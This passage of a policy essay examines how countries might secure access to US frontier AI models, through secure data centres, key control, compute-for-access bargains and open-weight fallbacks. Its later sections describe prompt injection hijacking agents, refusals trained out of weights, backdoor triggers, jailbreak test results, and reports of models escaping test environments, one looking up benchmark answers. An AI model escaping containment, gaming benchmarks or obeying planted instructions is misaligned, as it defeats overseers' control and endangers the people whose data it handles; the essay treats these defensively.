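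RAND's design may partly compensate by keeping attackers away from the chips. That should work better against foreign spies than against a host government, which can take control of the building and spend months examining the hardware. So a developer that sends weights abroad today still has to trust the host government to some extent.

A host also has no recognised certificate to show a developer that its data centre is secure. IAPS found no security standard written for AI data centres, and FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* concludes that the most common general standards were not designed for AI training. In July, the US standards agency NIST published a draft threat analysis, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), but it offers only basic recommendations. IAPS argues that a full standard would let governments write security requirements into their export rules. It could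 particularly help third countries, because they would know in advance what they had to build.

### Brookings' case against frontier sites overseas

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) raises four concerns from the US perspective but does not oppose foreign sites. It considers which models and kinds of work could go to which countries, and under what conditions. The project has support from Google.org, the charitable arm of Google, which builds data centres around the world.

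Brookings worries first about theft and sabotage, especially at sites where developers train models or do research. A centre like RAND's would hold a finished model but no training data and little of the developer's research. A thief could steal the model but would learn less about how to build the next one than at a training or research site.

Brookings also warns that foreign law could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates, even in an allied country. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the decryption keys in its home country, so that local staff have no keys to hand over. Europeans who use American cloud companies have the same concern about American law.

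A third objection is that the United States could come to depend on its hosts. If a large share of American AI ran abroad, the host states could use that dependence as leverage in a dispute, and moving the data centres would be slow and expensive. This is a strong argument against putting huge training clusters in the Gulf, where President Trump announced agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025. It hardly applies to a small site in Lisbon that serves Portuguese agencies. American users would lose nothing if Portugal closed it, so the site would give Portugal little leverage over the United States.

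The last concern is physical attack. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off sprinklers that caused further damage. Brookings notes that reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones. If drones destroyed an inference site, the developer would lose equipment but still have the model elsewhere, while the host country would lose its service. A country that put everything in one secure building would no longer risk being cut off by an American order, but a single strike could cut it off instead. The danger varies with location, and Brookings is mainly concerned with unstable regions.

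Other American analysts see more benefit in building abroad. CNAS (2025) argued that the country that leads in deploying computing power worldwide will influence the rules for its use, and that American sites can crowd out Chinese ones. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that democracies have only a short time in which to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. *The Answer to America's Data Center Problem* (Duncan, Constant and colleagues, 2026) presents global partnerships as the answer to local opposition in the United States. These arguments are about American influence and capacity in general, so they support building data centres overseas but don't show that Washington should allow its most capable models to run in them.

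President Trump has taken the opposite position. On 20 November he said that American companies building AI data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". Daly and Cooper (2026), in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries*, report that he gave no details of how he would enforce the tax and had not yet told his officials about it. Better security would not answer his objection, because he wants the data centres built in the United States. A site that the host country built and paid for might escape the tax, but nobody can tell until the administration publishes a rule.

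### Who holds the keys

A secure data centre removes one reason for a developer to refuse, but hosting the model there would still require an American licence. The legal position may even be worse than with remote access, because it is doubtful that remote use of a model counts as an export, while sending the weights to Lisbon much more clearly does. The host would have to get permission before the model arrived, and the US government could attach conditions to that permission or withdraw it later.

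How much control the developer keeps afterwards depends on who controls the decryption keys. Nvidia has published a design in which a developer can run its model in a customer's building and keep exclusive control of the weights. The customer decides which requests go in, where the answers go and what the system records. Both sides can check that the approved software is running and that nobody has tampered with it.

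The weights arrive at the data centre encrypted. The chips then produce a signed statement of their hardware and software, a step called attestation. If the statement is satisfactory, the developer releases the key, and the chips decrypt the weights inside their protected memory. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes the same order, with decryption only after the secure hardware has verified its surroundings. Anthropic treats this kind of protection as one part of its wider effort to secure its models.

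The process also gives the developer an off switch. Protected memory normally loses its contents when the power goes off, so the chips need the key again after a restart, and the developer can refuse to release it. As this technology improves, the developer will feel safer about sending its weights abroad, but the host will be able to do less with them once the developer stops cooperating.

There are three main ways to divide control. The host can stop the model in all of them, since it can cut the power.

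| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | How the developer can stop the model | How the US government can stop it | What the host has after a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-operated | The developer | Switch it off or withhold the key | Order the developer to do so | The building, and perhaps the chips |
| Jointly operated | Each side holds a part | Refuse its part at the next restart | Order the developer to refuse | A working model until a restart or an agreed expiry date |
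| Host-operated with licensed weights | The host | End the licence and the updates, with no physical means of stopping the model | Withdraw permission and threaten penalties | A working copy that gets no updates |

Suppose Fable 5 had been running in a data centre in Lisbon on 12 June. The order covered foreign nationals outside the United States, so if Anthropic had operated the site, it would still have had to cut off Portuguese users within the same 90 minutes. If Portugal had held its own keys, it could have kept the model running, but it would have been breaching its licence and defying the US government, which could have responded by blocking new models and replacement chips.

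Joint operation by the developer and the host would protect the host against a cut-off only if the rules for copying the model differed from the rules for running it. The draft standard already requires two people to approve the most sensitive operations. But if each side held part of a key and the model needed both parts to start, either side could prevent it from starting. This would protect the developer from unauthorised copying but leave the host exposed to a cut-off. To protect the host as well, both sides would have to agree before anyone copied or changed the weights, but an approved model could keep running, and restart after a power failure, without further approval from the developer.

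Developers have good reasons to resist this. They could not withdraw a model if they discovered that it was dangerous or that someone was using it for attacks. They would also object to giving the host all the keys, because a host that can decrypt the weights can probably copy them. The most secure sites might help the host, because a site with no ordinary network connection is hard to switch off remotely unless its designers include a way to do it.

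Putting an expiry date on the key could narrow the disagreement. The developer might issue a key that works for six months and renew it every month, so that the host would always have at least five months left when a dispute began. The developer and host would have to negotiate a contract to secure this promise, and the US government would have to license the arrangement.

For most hosts, a key that lasted six to eight months would provide most of the practical benefit of a permanent licence. A model stops improving once it is cut off, and six months later, at the rate METR measured, the best public models could handle tasks about three times as long. Open-weight models would probably have caught up with the old copy by then or soon afterwards, though a government that refused to use Chinese models would wait somewhat longer.

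## What countries can offer in return for guaranteed access

A secure site in Lisbon is no use until an American developer agrees to put a model there and the US government licenses it, and both will ask what they get in return. After the June order, several allies tried to regain access through diplomacy before deciding what to offer. They mostly got access for particular organisations, some of it months late.

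### What allies got after June 2026

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the order. At the opening dinner on 15 June, several delegations talked to US officials, mainly Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use the restricted models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. A trusted country might have been able to decide which of its hospitals and banks used the models, but if the partners are companies, Washington can decide on each one.

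The access that followed went to organisations. Before the order, Anthropic had opened Mythos to selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, communications, power and water. When the controls ended, it resumed a planned expansion to 150 more organisations, according to *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

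The dispute continued before NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. European allies wanted the models for their own cyber defence, but at first only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate them. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the official agenda to barely mention the subject. Allies kept dealing with Washington and the developers separately, and even Britain briefly lost early access to new models that autumn.

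The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access to Mythos 5 in September. *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing it. *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (Nieuws.nl, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised access three months earlier, and that the two sides then negotiated how far ENISA could use the model. *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (BDM, 2026) reports that negotiations took five months in total. ENISA did not get the newer Mythos 5.1. OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra.

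The delay removed much of the benefit. Anthropic's first partners could use Mythos 5 for almost five months, apart from the June shutdown, before anyone could download a model with comparable hacking abilities, Kimi K3.1 Pro. ENISA had eight weeks of access before that point, and European power companies outside Anthropic's programme had none.

### How compute for access would work

Allies with land and electricity to spare can offer them to American AI companies, which need both. A new data centre in Virginia can wait four to seven years for a grid connection, according to *Sovereignty through managed dependence* (Merchant, 2026), a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. Leicht proposes that allies trade computing capacity for guaranteed access to models, and explained the idea at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that produces a podcast on AI.

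In Portugal's case, the government would offer a site with a grid connection, issue the permits quickly and perhaps subsidise the electricity. An American cloud company or developer would pay for the building and the chips. The developer would promise access parity, meaning that the Portuguese hospital would get each new model on the same day and on the same terms as a comparable American hospital. If the developer broke that promise, Portugal could cut off the power, and the owner would be unable to use the chips there.

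Portugal would have to build quickly. Leicht estimates that a big data centre would realistically take 18 to 24 months to build, and thinks a country that could deliver a gigawatt (about the output of a large nuclear reactor) in one to two years would have a good basis for a deal. Developers might also welcome a site abroad because it would make them less dependent on one government and less exposed to American opposition to data centres.

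A shutdown's cost to the owner shows how strong the threat is. If a one-gigawatt site costs $40 billion, mostly for chips, and the owner writes this off evenly over five years, the site loses $8 billion in value each year whether it runs or not. A month without power would waste about $670 million, and an 18-day shutdown, as long as the one in June, would waste about $400 million.

The real loss could be larger, because when chips are scarce the owner could lose more in sales than in write-offs. It could also be smaller. An owner who moved the chips to another site within six months would lose only about $4 billion in write-offs, plus the cost of the move. Portugal has little to withdraw until the site opens, and its threat then weakens as the chips lose value. Their remaining value is $16 billion after three years and zero after five, unless the owner has installed new chips. Portugal would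 therefore do well to ask for a new promise with each new generation of chips.

The company making the promise also might not own the site. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so if Anthropic broke its promise, Amazon or Google might bear the loss. The contract would have to bind both the developer and the site's owner, or let the owner recover its losses from the developer.

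Cutting the power is also too severe a response to a small breach. If a developer released a model in Portugal two weeks late, the government would be very unlikely to close a site that paid local taxes and perhaps served the country's hospitals. Developers would find smaller penalties more believable, such as losing the electricity subsidy for each week of delay.

### When a US order forbids delivery

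The contract works best against choices the developer makes itself, such as putting foreign customers last when chips run short. It is less effective against a US export order, which the developer has to obey whatever it has promised. Commercial contracts often excuse a company from obligations that the law forbids it to meet, and the developer's lawyers would ask for such a clause. Portugal would therefore need the right to cut the power even when a US order had caused the breach.

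Leicht expects that right to work through lobbying. The developer, the site's owner and suppliers such as Nvidia would all have money at stake, so they would press the US government to exempt countries where they had data centres. Leicht thinks narrow exemptions for allies are fairly easy to get if someone involved in the discussions has a reason to ask for one.

The June episode gives this only limited support. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to get the order lifted, and its American customers had lost the model too, yet the controls lasted 18 days. A large site abroad would give a developer more reason to challenge the doubtful legal basis of such an order in court, but the lawsuit could easily last longer than the model stays at the frontier.

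Withdrawing the power might also provoke the US government, which could treat the move as an attack on American property and respond with tariffs or limits on chips. Investors would foresee that risk and ask for better terms before building anything.

The site would give the US government leverage over Portugal as well. IFP, a Washington think tank, advised the Commerce Department to promote American-run cloud services abroad, partly because the operator can revoke access. Merchant expects contracts and local law to help a host country resist an American instruction, but not to guarantee that it succeeds. The US government could cut off the service even though Portugal could shut down the machines, so the contract would protect Portugal only if the US government cared about keeping the machines running.

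### Parity for businesses, defenders and governments

What a country must offer in return for equal access depends on who will use it. Leicht distinguishes ordinary commercial access from access for trusted cyber defenders and for governments.

| Who gets parity | What they would get | What Washington would probably demand | What the host can best offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses and the public | Any model on general sale in the United States | Ordinary customer checks | Data-centre capacity |
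| Trusted cyber defenders | Restricted models such as Mythos 5 | Approved security at each organisation, and limits on Chinese ties | Security cooperation, with capacity as an extra inducement |
| Government agencies | Restricted models, possibly on classified systems | A shared security standard for agencies and sites, and limits on Chinese ties | Defence and intelligence cooperation |

Leicht considers commercial parity a modest request because a model that the US government lets every American company buy without a thorough check cannot be too dangerous for a British company to buy. He calls the June order a "red herring" because Americans lost access to Fable 5 too, so the order did not breach parity.

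That is true only because Anthropic could not tell its foreign customers from its American ones. The letter required Anthropic to treat the two groups differently, which Leicht thinks Washington would find hard to justify. If Anthropic can identify its customers' nationality next time, obeying an identical letter would breach commercial parity.

Approved American organisations got Mythos 5 back before foreign partners did, which was a clear breach of the defenders' tier. Leicht thinks a data centre would have done little to prevent this, because the US government would first want to know that each foreign organisation was secure.

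That check would cover ties to China. The interviewer, Tom Reed, mentioned a *Wired* report that named SK Telecom as the South Korean partner whose access to Mythos had worried the administration, which alleged that the company had links to China. Whether or not that helped prompt the June order, South Korean and German companies that earn much of their income in China should expect questions about their owners, suppliers and staff there. Some may decide that early access to a cyber model isn't worth the business they would have to give up.

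### Deals in the Gulf, Norway and Britain

The United Arab Emirates agreed in May 2025 to host a very large campus of American AI chips. Leicht describes the negotiations as difficult for the Emirates, which could hardly ask for more than permission to import the chips. According to IFP, senior US officials worked intensively for a year on the AI agreements with the Emirates. American officials worried about chips being diverted to China, so the Emirates had to make security concessions to get permission to build.

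Qatar's more recent deal follows the same pattern. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Two-thirds are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will run, and the rest are for QAI, the national AI company. Qatar accepted strict rules on physical and remote access to the chips and on checking customers, and the department will monitor compliance. The announcement contains no promise about access to models. It came three days after President Trump threatened to tax American companies that build AI data centres abroad, so a host country cannot be sure which policy will apply to its site.

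Norway looked better placed, as a close ally with plenty of hydroelectric power. OpenAI planned a data centre there, Stargate Norway, but then partly withdrew, and Microsoft took over the project. Leicht sees the project as an early step towards trading compute for access, though it was negotiated before governments felt an urgent need for guarantees. Other host countries could also see a project change owners. If OpenAI had promised Norway parity in return for the site, Norway would have needed a clause that kept the promise in force after OpenAI stepped back.

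Britain tried an agreement between governments, the UK–US Technology Prosperity Deal of 2025, which covered several technologies and included new data centres. In December 2025 the United States brought food safety standards into the talks, and OpenAI later pulled back from its part of the construction, citing copyright rules and energy prices. Merchant blames the deal's terms, which made it depend on progress in unrelated trade matters and so let Washington suspend it as a punishment.

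Leicht concludes from this that host countries should make their deals with developers, which need computing power and will lobby to keep it. But developers also change their plans, as OpenAI's retreats in Norway and Britain show. None of these deals is known to include a promise of parity, so none tested such a contract. They do show that hosts have so far used their bargaining power to get data centres built at all.

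### Chips, minerals, customers and shares

According to an Axios story carried by Ya Libnan, the White House now judges allies by how they can help the United States win the AI race. That favours countries with a place in the supply chain. Merchant argues that an asset gives a country real bargaining power if AI production depends on it, engineers cannot design around it, and few other sources exist.

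Dutch lithography machines meet all these conditions. South Korean memory comes close, since two of the three main makers of the fast memory in AI chips, SK Hynix and Samsung, are Korean. But withholding either would take effect slowly. If ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, existing data centres would keep running and TSMC could go on using the machines it has, so the shortage would take months or years to develop, whereas an American developer can cut off a foreign country in 90 minutes. ASML also makes a crucial part, the light source, in San Diego, which gives the US government a way to retaliate.

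These assets are more useful for getting a country included from the start. In *Forging a Pax Silica*, Leicht imagines an alliance in which each ally supplies something the United States needs and in return takes a close part in the American AI economy. Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. In August the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies (PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026)). In November the United States, India and eight other countries signed a declaration on protecting supply chains (Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026)). A promise to trade in chips and minerals does not oblige anyone to supply a model, so a member would still have to negotiate access to models.

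Minerals helped Australia start such a negotiation. In October 2025, the United States agreed to work on a technology deal with Australia as part of a package that also covered critical minerals and defence. The United States wants mineral suppliers outside China because China produces 98 per cent of the world's gallium and processes about 90 per cent of its rare earths. But Merchant compares projected supplies from outside China and finds that Australia's share is large enough to give it leverage in only one product, the magnet metals neodymium and praseodymium. Gallium could become another if Australia built a second refinery.

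A country can also make itself valuable as a customer. The more its companies spend on American models, the more revenue a developer loses by cutting them off. But a cutoff would also hurt the country more as its hospitals and factories build the models into their work. And while chips are scarce, the developer can sell the freed computing capacity to other customers. Spreading the spending across several developers would limit the damage from one company's decision, but not from a government order covering all of them.

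Buying shares in AI companies gives even less control, because an American company has to obey an export order no matter who owns it. A large investor might still get a contractual promise of access from a developer that needs money. Shares are better understood as insurance, because if a few American companies earn most of the profits from AI, a foreign pension fund that owns part of them gets some of that money back.

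Countries could ask for more if they bargained together. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that Washington has more leverage over countries one at a time than over a united bloc. But a bloc is hard to keep together. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* recalls that most US allies said nothing when the Trump administration imposed 50 per cent tariffs on Brazil over the trial of its former president. Competition for data centres also divides countries. Merchant urges Australia to move first to become the place where American developers train models abroad, and names Canada as its closest rival. Developers could use each host's offer to press the other for better terms. The hosts could limit this by agreeing on one parity clause and refusing to sign anything weaker.

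### Turning to China

The most aggressive threat would be to side with China. The argument is that if the United States withheld its best models, middle powers would have no reason to keep supplying it with chips and machines, and could trade them to Chinese companies for Chinese AI.

Countries that are not close US allies already seem to benefit from keeping their options open between Washington and Beijing. IFP names Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria among the states with strong reasons to do this. It advises the US government to spend its export money in contested markets such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia rather than in the European Union, where American companies are already strong. Under this approach, a country that might choose China would get more attention than one that will not. But for countries that are not close allies, IFP prefers American-run cloud services, which the operator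 can switch off, so hedging may bring them cheaper AI without making their access more secure.

An ally would find it much harder to use this threat. Japan and most of Europe rely on the United States for their defence, and would risk losing that as well as access to AI. Selling advanced lithography machines to China would also destroy the trust that Washington requires before it shares restricted models. Merchant calls such a threat incoherent for Australia, whose minerals and data-centre sites are valuable to the United States because Australia is a reliable ally.

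An ally can in any case download Chinese open-weight models without threatening anybody, though they are no substitute for the newest American ones.

### Managed dependence and its critics

Merchant argues for accepting dependence on the United States and negotiating its terms. In Merchant's view, Australia cannot afford to build frontier models, and Australian-owned data centres would still need American-designed chips. Merchant concludes that sovereignty should mean "managed dependence", in which a government explicitly aims for good access terms and tries to make them politically harder to withdraw.

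Australia would negotiate with the US government, AI developers and cloud companies. It would seek a technology deal with the US government that does not depend on other trade talks and that exempts Australia from export controls on frontier models. Developers would promise Australian agencies the same models at the same time as American agencies, and promise Australian businesses equal treatment on release dates and prices. Australia would give cloud companies planning approval and grid connections in return for commitments on capacity, continuity and price.

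Existing agreements fall well short of this. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic covers safety research, economic data and forecasts of infrastructure needs. Britain has memoranda with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that commit each company to deploying AI in government, but they do not cover terms for British businesses.

Merchant's best precedent is AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. Under the pact, the United States certified that Australia's export controls were comparable to its own, which opened the way to defence trade without licences. Australia could ask for the same treatment for AI models. But the certification did not exempt Australians from the June order. That is a good reason to want a written exemption for models, though it also casts doubt on whether Australia's record as an ally would be enough to get one.

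In *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, the competition economist Cristina Caffarra (2026) rejects this whole approach for Europe and criticizes Leicht's essay "Alliance Engine". She says Leicht used to mock Europe's plans for "industrial AI" but now concedes that European companies have valuable data and engineering skill. Since these companies lack frontier models of their own, he wants them to work closely with the American laboratories that have them. Caffarra says this fails "basic economics" and would lead to further capture by American companies.

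A German machine-tool maker that builds its production around one American model could find it expensive to leave, a concern familiar from cloud computing. The supplier could then raise its prices, and it might also learn enough from the company's data to help rival manufacturers. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, published in November, Caffarra objects mainly to the idea that Europe should make almost any concession to get the latest models, and less to the claim that it needs them. The scenario *Europe 2031*, for example, proposed energy and permitting incentives for American cloud companies.

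Leicht gave part of an answer in an interview before the attack. A medicine designed by AI still has to be tested and manufactured, so American developers need European industry too. If European companies control steps that the Americans cannot easily replace, each side can hurt the other by leaving. He also expects the cloud companies to pay for the data centres. Merchant accepts that developers may raise prices once customers are locked in, and wants governments to agree terms while customers still have a choice.

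The disagreement is largely about how much the Americans would lose. A company gains no leverage over its supplier by renting a model and handing over its data, but it is in a much stronger position if it keeps its data, can switch between several models and owns a production step that nobody else has mastered. Leicht's plan could leave companies in either position, depending on the contracts.

The cost of subsidising electricity partly answers Caffarra's question about price. A one-gigawatt site running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so every €10 per megawatt-hour of subsidy costs €88 million a year. That might be a fair price for a reliable guarantee. The larger sacrifice is the electricity itself, because the site would use about a sixth as much as all of Portugal does now. Most hospitals and businesses can do without the newest model, so a government should be wary of giving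 up that much for commercial parity alone, especially when a US order could suspend that parity.

### Countries with little to offer

A country without spare electricity, rare minerals or a large market has few of these options, but it can still benefit from the rivalry between the United States and China. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups of companies for its programme to export American AI, which gives them priority in export reviews (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). IFP wants such groups to offer small packages as well as whole data centres, because China could otherwise win poorer markets with modest offers.

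The help is likely to be limited. The two US agencies that would probably finance the programme have about $305 billion to spend over six years, which must also cover transport, energy and everything else they support. American cloud companies expected to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone. The US government also has too few diplomats to spend a year negotiating with each of dozens of countries, as it did with the Emirates.

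Large projects can be a poor fit for a country's needs. Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya that has reportedly stalled, and IFP cites it as a reason to match projects to real demand. A country in Kenya's position would gain more from a cloud contract sized for its hospitals and tax offices. It could buy jointly with its neighbours and ask the developer for terms as good as those any other foreign government gets. Such a clause would be a small concession for the developer, and it would give a small country any better terms that a stronger one had negotiated.

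The country still could not retaliate by cutting off a power supply if the developer or Washington broke the agreement. For essential services, it is therefore safer to rely on a weaker model that the country already holds than on the agreement.

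## Running open-weight models safely as a fallback

A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever Washington, Beijing or the developer decides. If Portugal's health service had a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the chips to run it, an order like the one of 12 June might make its hospitals' summaries somewhat worse but would not stop them. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this kind of fallback for critical services. They want countries to store the weights themselves, because a website can remove the file and a company hosting the model can end the service.

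The US government gives its own national security agencies similar advice. A June 2026 presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, tells them to use commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems.

Downloading a model secures only part of what a country needs. If the developer never publishes a successor, the model will fall further behind every month. The model also needs hardware to run, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3. Whoever runs the model also takes over the safety work that a closed developer does for its customers. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to the whole service. If someone finds a similar weakness in a self-hosted model, its operator has to deal with it.

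### What can go wrong

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out. According to Gomes, Britain's AI Security Institute found that this takes a few dozen examples and a few minutes. In 2024 researchers compromised a closed OpenAI model through the company's service for customising models, using as few as ten examples and spending less than $0.20. Closed models therefore have the same weakness if their developers let customers train them further. But OpenAI can change that service or cancel an account, while Moonshot has no control over weights that people have already downloaded.

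A health service is more likely to weaken its model by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research showing that users can accidentally damage a model's safety training when they fine-tune it (train it further) for another purpose, and that standard tests often miss the damage. A model fine-tuned on Portuguese discharge letters might write better letters but also give dangerous advice more readily.

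Developers cannot recall a flawed release either. If Moonshot found a serious fault in Kimi K3.1 Pro, it could publish a corrected version, but every existing copy would keep the fault until its owner replaced it.

Other faults may be impossible to detect. Publishing a model's weights does not reveal the data or rewards that shaped them, so the think tank ORF Middle East argues that open-weight models only move the opacity from the supplier to the model. The model could have a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has trained it to show only after a particular trigger. Testing can't rule this out, because the tests may never include the trigger.

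In everyday office work, the danger is that strangers could hijack an agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email, by hiding instructions in text it reads. For example, a hospital's agent might forward the patient list to an outside address if a letter included that instruction in white type, which a person wouldn't see.

### How Chinese models have done in tests

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has measured several of these weaknesses, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports the results from September 2025. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model in the study, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied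 with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

Political bias can depend on the language of the question. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. A Mexican tax office would therefore probably not notice the censorship, but a foreign ministry using the model to analyse Chinese news could be badly misled.

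Newer models have done better on hijacking. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers planted malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents, using whichever of 31 publicly known attacks worked best against each model. GLM-5.2 never followed the planted instructions. When the testers switched to an automated system that kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted for longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

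GLM-5.2 was less consistent in refusing harmful requests. It refused most requests that stated a malicious purpose, even when testers used a public jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved writing working exploits. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on the risk of misuse, because the testers used only prompts and left the model's safety training in place.

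CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which has an interest in the test results. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Less than nine months later, he signed the letter that cut foreigners off from Fable 5. CAISI's favourable findings on GLM-5.2 are some evidence that its testers report their results honestly.

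The security company F5 gives GLM-5.2 a much lower ranking. On its July 2026 index of resistance to jailbreaks and planted instructions, GLM-5.2 scored about 47, compared with 81 for an Alibaba model, 74 for one from Xiaomi and 93 for Claude Sonnet 5. F5's index combines two kinds of attack that CAISI tests separately, which may explain part of the disagreement. An organisation can't reliably judge a model's security from its maker's nationality or a single published score, so it has to test the particular model it intends to use.

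### Moonshot's removal of hacking material

Moonshot tried a different kind of safeguard with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Instead of relying only on refusals, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, so that the model would have less dangerous knowledge to give away. Moonshot then compared the result with a version trained without the cuts, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the scores:

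| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 per cent. But the released model still solved about 90 per cent as many tasks as the uncut version, and more than twice as many as its predecessor. General programming skill probably explains much of this remaining ability. Moonshot reports that the model came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test, and a model that understands unfamiliar code that well can work out many attacks on its own.

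In UK AISI's later tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 and refused no hacking task, which also suggests that removing the data had a modest effect. An attacker who wanted the missing skill could download DeepSeek's model instead. Removing data is still worth doing, because restoring the lost knowledge means finding it and teaching it to the model again, which should take more work than training out a refusal. But removal also makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks to stop them.

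### A deployment from start to finish

Suppose Portugal's health service wants a model that can summarise records and sort incoming letters if its American AI service stops. It would start by testing two or three open-weight models on its own work, in Portuguese. The tests should include misleading records, questions whose answers the staff already know, and letters with hidden instructions.

After choosing a model, the service would download the weights from the developer's official page and calculate their cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the hash matches the one the developer published, nobody has tampered with the file since its release, though it could still contain a fault the developer put there. Staff would then store copies in at least two places, together with the licence and the software needed to run the model. Even the largest open-weight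 models fit on a few storage drives, so spare copies cost little.

The model also has to work properly on the new machines. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in a compressed form that needs less memory, and reproduced the developer's published scores on two tests to check that neither the compression nor a wrong setting had damaged it. Even leaving out the developer's recommended prompt lowered GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests by 5 to 10 per cent.

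Next, the service would put the model on an isolated network. Weights are only numbers, so they cannot send patient records to Beijing, but the programs around them can open connections, and an agent can use those programs. The network should block outgoing traffic, because instructing the model to stay inside may not be enough. Constantin reports that Kimi K3 escaped a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. OpenAI had a worse failure in July. It was running several models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed was isolated, and they found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models.

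Separate filters would check what goes into the model and what comes out. They might remove invisible text from letters, block requests for dangerous material and stop an answer that contains a long list of patient names. An ordinary user cannot remove these filters by retraining the model, because they run on the health service's own servers. But they will miss some attacks and block some legitimate work. For example, a filter that looks for questions about poisons would hinder a doctor treating an overdose.

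The strictest limits should apply to agents. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend giving each agent only the passwords it needs, keeping it in its own part of the network, and making every permission easy to withdraw. An agent that sorts letters needs to read them and assign them to a department, but it does not need to send email or open the whole patient database. If a hidden instruction hijacks it, it may send a letter to the wrong department, but it cannot send out the patient database. A person should approve any action that would be hard to undo, such as cancelling an operation.

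Moonshot warns that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises customers to set explicit limits. Logs should record each request, the documents the model read and every action it took, so that the staff can see when this happens. An alarm should alert them if an agent suddenly opens thousands of records. The logs will contain medical information, so they need as much protection as the records.

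If the service later fine-tunes the model on its own letters, it should rerun all the original tests, including those that seem unrelated to letters. It should also keep the original model so it can switch back if the new one is less safe.

Finally, the service would test new open-weight models every few months and switch when one is clearly better or someone finds a serious flaw in the current model. It would also rehearse an emergency by turning off the American service for an afternoon and moving the work to the fallback. Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, as well as an open-weight model. A Portuguese ministry might reasonably refuse to send patient records to a Chinese company's service. It could use two American suppliers instead, but a single US order could then stop both.

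### Other people's copies

These precautions can make an open-weight model reasonably safe for an organisation's own work, but they have no effect on others who have downloaded it.

| Risk | What the health service can do | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone trains out the refusals | Control who may alter its copy, and run its own filters | Criminals doing the same to their copies |
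| A flaw comes to light after release | Repair or replace its copy | Other copies keeping the flaw |
| The model has a hidden behaviour or bias | Test it, isolate it and have people check important answers | A trigger that no test includes |
| A document hijacks an agent | Limit what the agent may do, and require approval | Attackers practising on an identical model |

Attackers who know which model a hospital uses can try thousands of hidden instructions on their own copy until one works, without the hospital noticing. This is a good reason to rely more on restricting an agent's permissions than on the model's ability to detect such instructions.

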